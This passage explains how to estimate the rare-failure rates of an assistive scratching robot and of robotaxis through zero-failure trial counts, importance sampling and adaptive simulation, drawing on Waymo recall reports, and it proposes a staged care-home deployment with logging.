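The expert's headset session doesn't cover gradual change either. The robot was simulated, so nothing wore out, and one expert's attack doesn't reproduce the habits that residents form over months. Experts also try only what they think of and what the equipment allows. In the headset, the expert could move a simulated body but couldn't drape a blanket over it. And because the expert was trying to cause collisions, the session would not have drawn attention to a gradual increase in the time the robot took to find the itch.

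A tester can fill part of this gap in simulation, where wear is easy to imitate. The tester makes the force reading 20 per cent too low, or loosens a joint, and runs the search again. Carers can suggest more situations to test by describing accidents they have seen with hoists and wheelchairs. Both methods widen the test, but finding out how often failures happen requires counting them during deployment.

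### How much use is enough

Under the formula for a trial without breaches, testers need 29,956 independent interactions without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. One resident using the robot 20 times a day would take just over four years to reach that number, and fifty residents using it at the same rate would take 30 days.

However, the fifty residents' interactions aren't independent. Each resident contributes about 600, and even a correlation of 0.01 between one person's interactions would make the total equivalent to only about 4,300 independent ones. A month without failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,400, a bound seven times weaker than the manager might think.

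In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. If human drivers have, in round figures, one death per 100 million miles, driverless cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that they have a lower death rate.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is close to 300 million, but at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars over that distance. *Data*, a newspaper article on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed when another car hit them. The robotaxi may not have been at fault, but a comparison with human drivers has to count such crashes for both. With one death,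 the distance needed rises to about 474 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Measuring more common outcomes takes much less driving. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the areas where it operates. Waymo calculated these rates itself, but there is some independent support. According to Clubic, the research institute of the US car insurers studied 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, though, the robotaxis had 4 per cent more crashes of all kinds than human drivers.

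### Why an update can restart the count

The 300 million miles would have to come from one unchanged driver, but developers keep changing the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a failure that one such change introduced. Robotaxis stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had for some time included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way.

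Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. Police issued 12 citations before the company finished replacing the software on 17 November, but nobody was hurt. A clean record from before August would not have been evidence about the new release, even though the engineers had not added the feature that misfired.

The August release was 11 weeks old when its replacement began to go out. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, a pace that covers about 42 million miles in 11 weeks. Over that distance, human drivers would have about nine serious-injury crashes and cause fewer than one death, so data from a single release can show an improvement in serious injuries but not in deaths.

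A tester can sometimes keep part of the old record. Suppose that the scratching robot has 29,956 clean interactions on file. Engineers can feed the recorded observations to the new policy and compare its actions with the old ones. If the actions match throughout an interaction, the new policy would have produced the same result. If they differ at any point, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. So

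new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of interactions in which the actions differ

If the actions differ in 300 of the interactions, the second term alone is 1 per cent, so the tester can't use the old record to show that the new policy fails less often than 1 time in 100. The tester can concentrate on situations like those 300. This works for a small repair to one rule. A retrained neural network will usually give slightly different actions almost everywhere, and small differences can grow over an episode, so the tester should normally restart the count at zero after retraining.

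### Shortening the wait with simulation

RIGID's training runs simulate 5,760 episodes in 12 core-hours. At that speed, the 29,956 episodes needed to check a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 62 core-hours, or a little over an hour on 48 cores, so a tester can simply run them in simulation for this robot. Checking a rate of 1 in 10 million the same way would take about 62,000 core-hours, and a simulator that has to draw realistic camera images may be much slower.

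Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then correcting for this. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs in real use, q(x) how often the tester simulates it, and f(x) equal to 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it doesn't. With n simulated episodes, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of f(x) · p(x)/q(x)

The episode's weight is p(x)/q(x). Suppose residents jerk their arms in one interaction in 1,000, and the robot fails in a tenth of those interactions and in no others. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary episodes would probably contain no failures. The tester instead simulates a jerk in half of the 1,000 episodes.

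| Episode | Share in real use | Share in simulation | Weight | Episodes run | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| No jerk | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.1 by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 526,000 episodes to be as precise.

The estimate depends on the 0.001 in the first row being correct. If residents jerk once in 100 interactions, the weight should be 0.02 and the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The simulated episodes would look the same in both cases, so running more of them can't reveal the mistake.

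The estimate also depends on which interactions the tester samples. Suppose the robot also fails in one ordinary interaction in 5,000. The 500 episodes without a jerk would contain no such failure 90 per cent of the time. The estimate would then stay near 1 in 10,000, although the true rate is about 3 in 10,000.

### Two ways to choose what to simulate

Testers rarely know beforehand which situations cause failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the results so far to choose the next tests. In each round, the method fits a statistical model that predicts how likely the system is to fail for any input, and how uncertain that prediction is. It then runs three tests: one where the model is uncertain, one to refine the predicted border between success and failure, and one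 sampled from the predicted failures, favouring those that would be common in operation. At the end, it estimates the failure rate from the model's predictions.

On three artificial problems with known answers, this method came within 1 per cent of the true failure rate after 999 tests. Ordinary sampling produced no estimate for one of them, even with over 250,000 tests. Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and 571 of 999 tests were failures. After weighting, the estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000, so ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests.

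However, a problem with only two inputs is easy. For such systems, Moss and colleagues apply the model to a grid of 500 by 500 points, and they warn that this may not scale. Six inputs at the same resolution would need more than 10¹⁶ points. They also acknowledge that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. They assume that approach angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If the standard deviation were 0.6 degrees, approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees would be almost five times as common.

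A scratching episode has 100 steps, and the person can do something different at each. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, deal with this by training a neural network to set the disturbance at each step based on the current state. The weight of an episode is the product of the ratios for all its steps. They compared the method with ordinary simulation in ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

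| System | Steps | Failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, ordinary simulation | Average error, state-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 fighter avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 9% |

The error was between 3 and 13 times smaller. Ordinary simulation would need about nine times as many runs for even a threefold improvement, because its error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The error for the pendulum may be smaller than the measured 6 per cent. Delecki and colleagues estimated the true failure rate from 10 million ordinary runs, which included only about 196 failures, so their estimate is itself uncertain by about 7 per cent.

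They also tried an older method that adjusts the disturbances without using the current state. The pendulum can fall to either side, but this method learned to push it only one way, and its estimate was 54 per cent too low. The estimate varied little between trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the missing failures. Importance-sampling estimates, like failure frontiers, can therefore be wrong because the search never reached some of the failures.

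The crosswalk is the closest of the four to the scratching task, because the method controls a person's movements. A tester still has to supply the probability of each movement in each state, which usually comes from real data or expert judgment, according to Delecki and colleagues. RIGID's naturalness score can't replace these probabilities, because a natural movement can be rare. A tester could use the synthetic human as the assumed user and RIGID's adversaries to make failures more common in the simulation, but the resulting failure rate would apply to the synthetic human. Estimating the rate for residents requires recordings of residents, which are best collected during deployment.

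### What happened to driverless cars

Waymo's later recalls show other kinds of failure appearing after years on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where fast roads had a higher risk of flooding.

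NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how construction zones on freeways took longer to deal with. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The company restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

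The problem continued, with eight more cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator is investigating the school-bus repair because most of the incidents happened after it.

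Another recall involved a memory failure. In May 2026, a robotaxi stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. Passing cars then hid the officer from view. According to Tiền Phong, the software didn't retain the instruction to stop, and the robotaxi drove into the junction and hit another vehicle. No single moment in this sequence is unusual, so a search that evaluates motion moment by moment, as RIGID's discriminator does, isn't specifically directed toward finding it.

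*Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) describes a similar problem at another robotaxi company.

The three official reports on Waymo don't describe which simulated tests the software had passed. Simulation may have missed these failures, or nobody may have simulated a hidden police officer. Either way, passing the company's pre-release checks did not mean that the list of failures was complete.

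A good average does not rule out failures. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the recalls are compatible with that figure because most of the incidents injured nobody. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that summary figures can play down unusual cases and minor incidents. The AUC can play them down too.

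The robotaxis make over 500,000 paid trips a week, so a failure that happens once in a million trips turns up about every two weeks. A care home with 1,000 robot interactions a day would wait almost three years for an equally rare failure, so manufacturers have good reason to pool reports from every home. A robotaxi usually meets each pedestrian for a few seconds, while an assistive robot works with the same person every day. The car records are therefore useful for studying rare events but contain little about fatigue or habits, so a care home has to look for those itself.

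### A staged deployment for the scratching robot

A care home can start with tight limits and relax them in stages as evidence accumulates. The manager first has to define what counts as a failure, such as an adversarialness of 0.40 or more, or any contact with the face.

| Stage | Limits | Clean interactions before the next stage | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daytime only, with a carer holding the stop button | 299 | 1 in 100 |
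| 2 | Daytime only, with a carer in the room | 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Day and evening, with a carer on call | 29,956, before any wider use | 1 in 10,000 |

These numbers are valid only if the interactions are independent, so the home should spread them over as many residents as possible. It should also count an interaction as a failure if the carer had to press the stop button to prevent harm. Otherwise, careful supervision would make the robot look safer than it is.

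With the residents' consent, the robot should log everything the policy receives, every action it takes, the software version and the time since its last service. A carer adds a free-text description and asks the resident where the itch was, since the reward can't be computed without the location. The engineers then score each failure with the same frozen discriminator that scored the frontier and keep the raw reward.

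| What the log shows | Response |
|---|---|
| An injury or a blow to the head | Stop all use that day, whatever the scores |
| A failure above the frontier | Stop use in that situation and reopen the whole search |
| A failure under the frontier, but of a new kind | Restrict that situation, add the failure to the list and search around it |
| A known kind of failure, more often than estimated | Correct the assumed behaviour and recalculate the failure rate |

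The last row needs a threshold. Suppose the simulation predicted a particular failure once in 10,000 interactions, but it happens three times in the first 5,000. If the prediction were right, there would be only a 1.4 per cent chance of seeing three or more, so the residents probably don't behave as the simulation assumed. The home should also keep updating a Good-Turing estimate to see whether new kinds of failure are still likely.

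Before reopening the search, the engineers should replay the failure in the simulator. If it doesn't recur, the simulator probably lacks something, such as the blanket, and a longer search would miss the failure again. If it does recur, they can run the widened search without giving it the failure as input, to check that it now finds failures of that kind. They then repair the robot, draw a new frontier, reset the count to zero, and return the robot to stage 1.

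The construction zones show that a limit can be lifted too early. After a repair, the home should count encounters with the situation that caused the failure, because thousands of ordinary interactions provide little evidence about it. If the robot failed when residents' arms sagged in the evening, the evidence has to come from tired residents in the evening. A robot barred from evening use can't collect that evidence, so the home should lift the limit through supervised evening sessions, with the carer staying in the room until 299 sessions have been completed without a failure.
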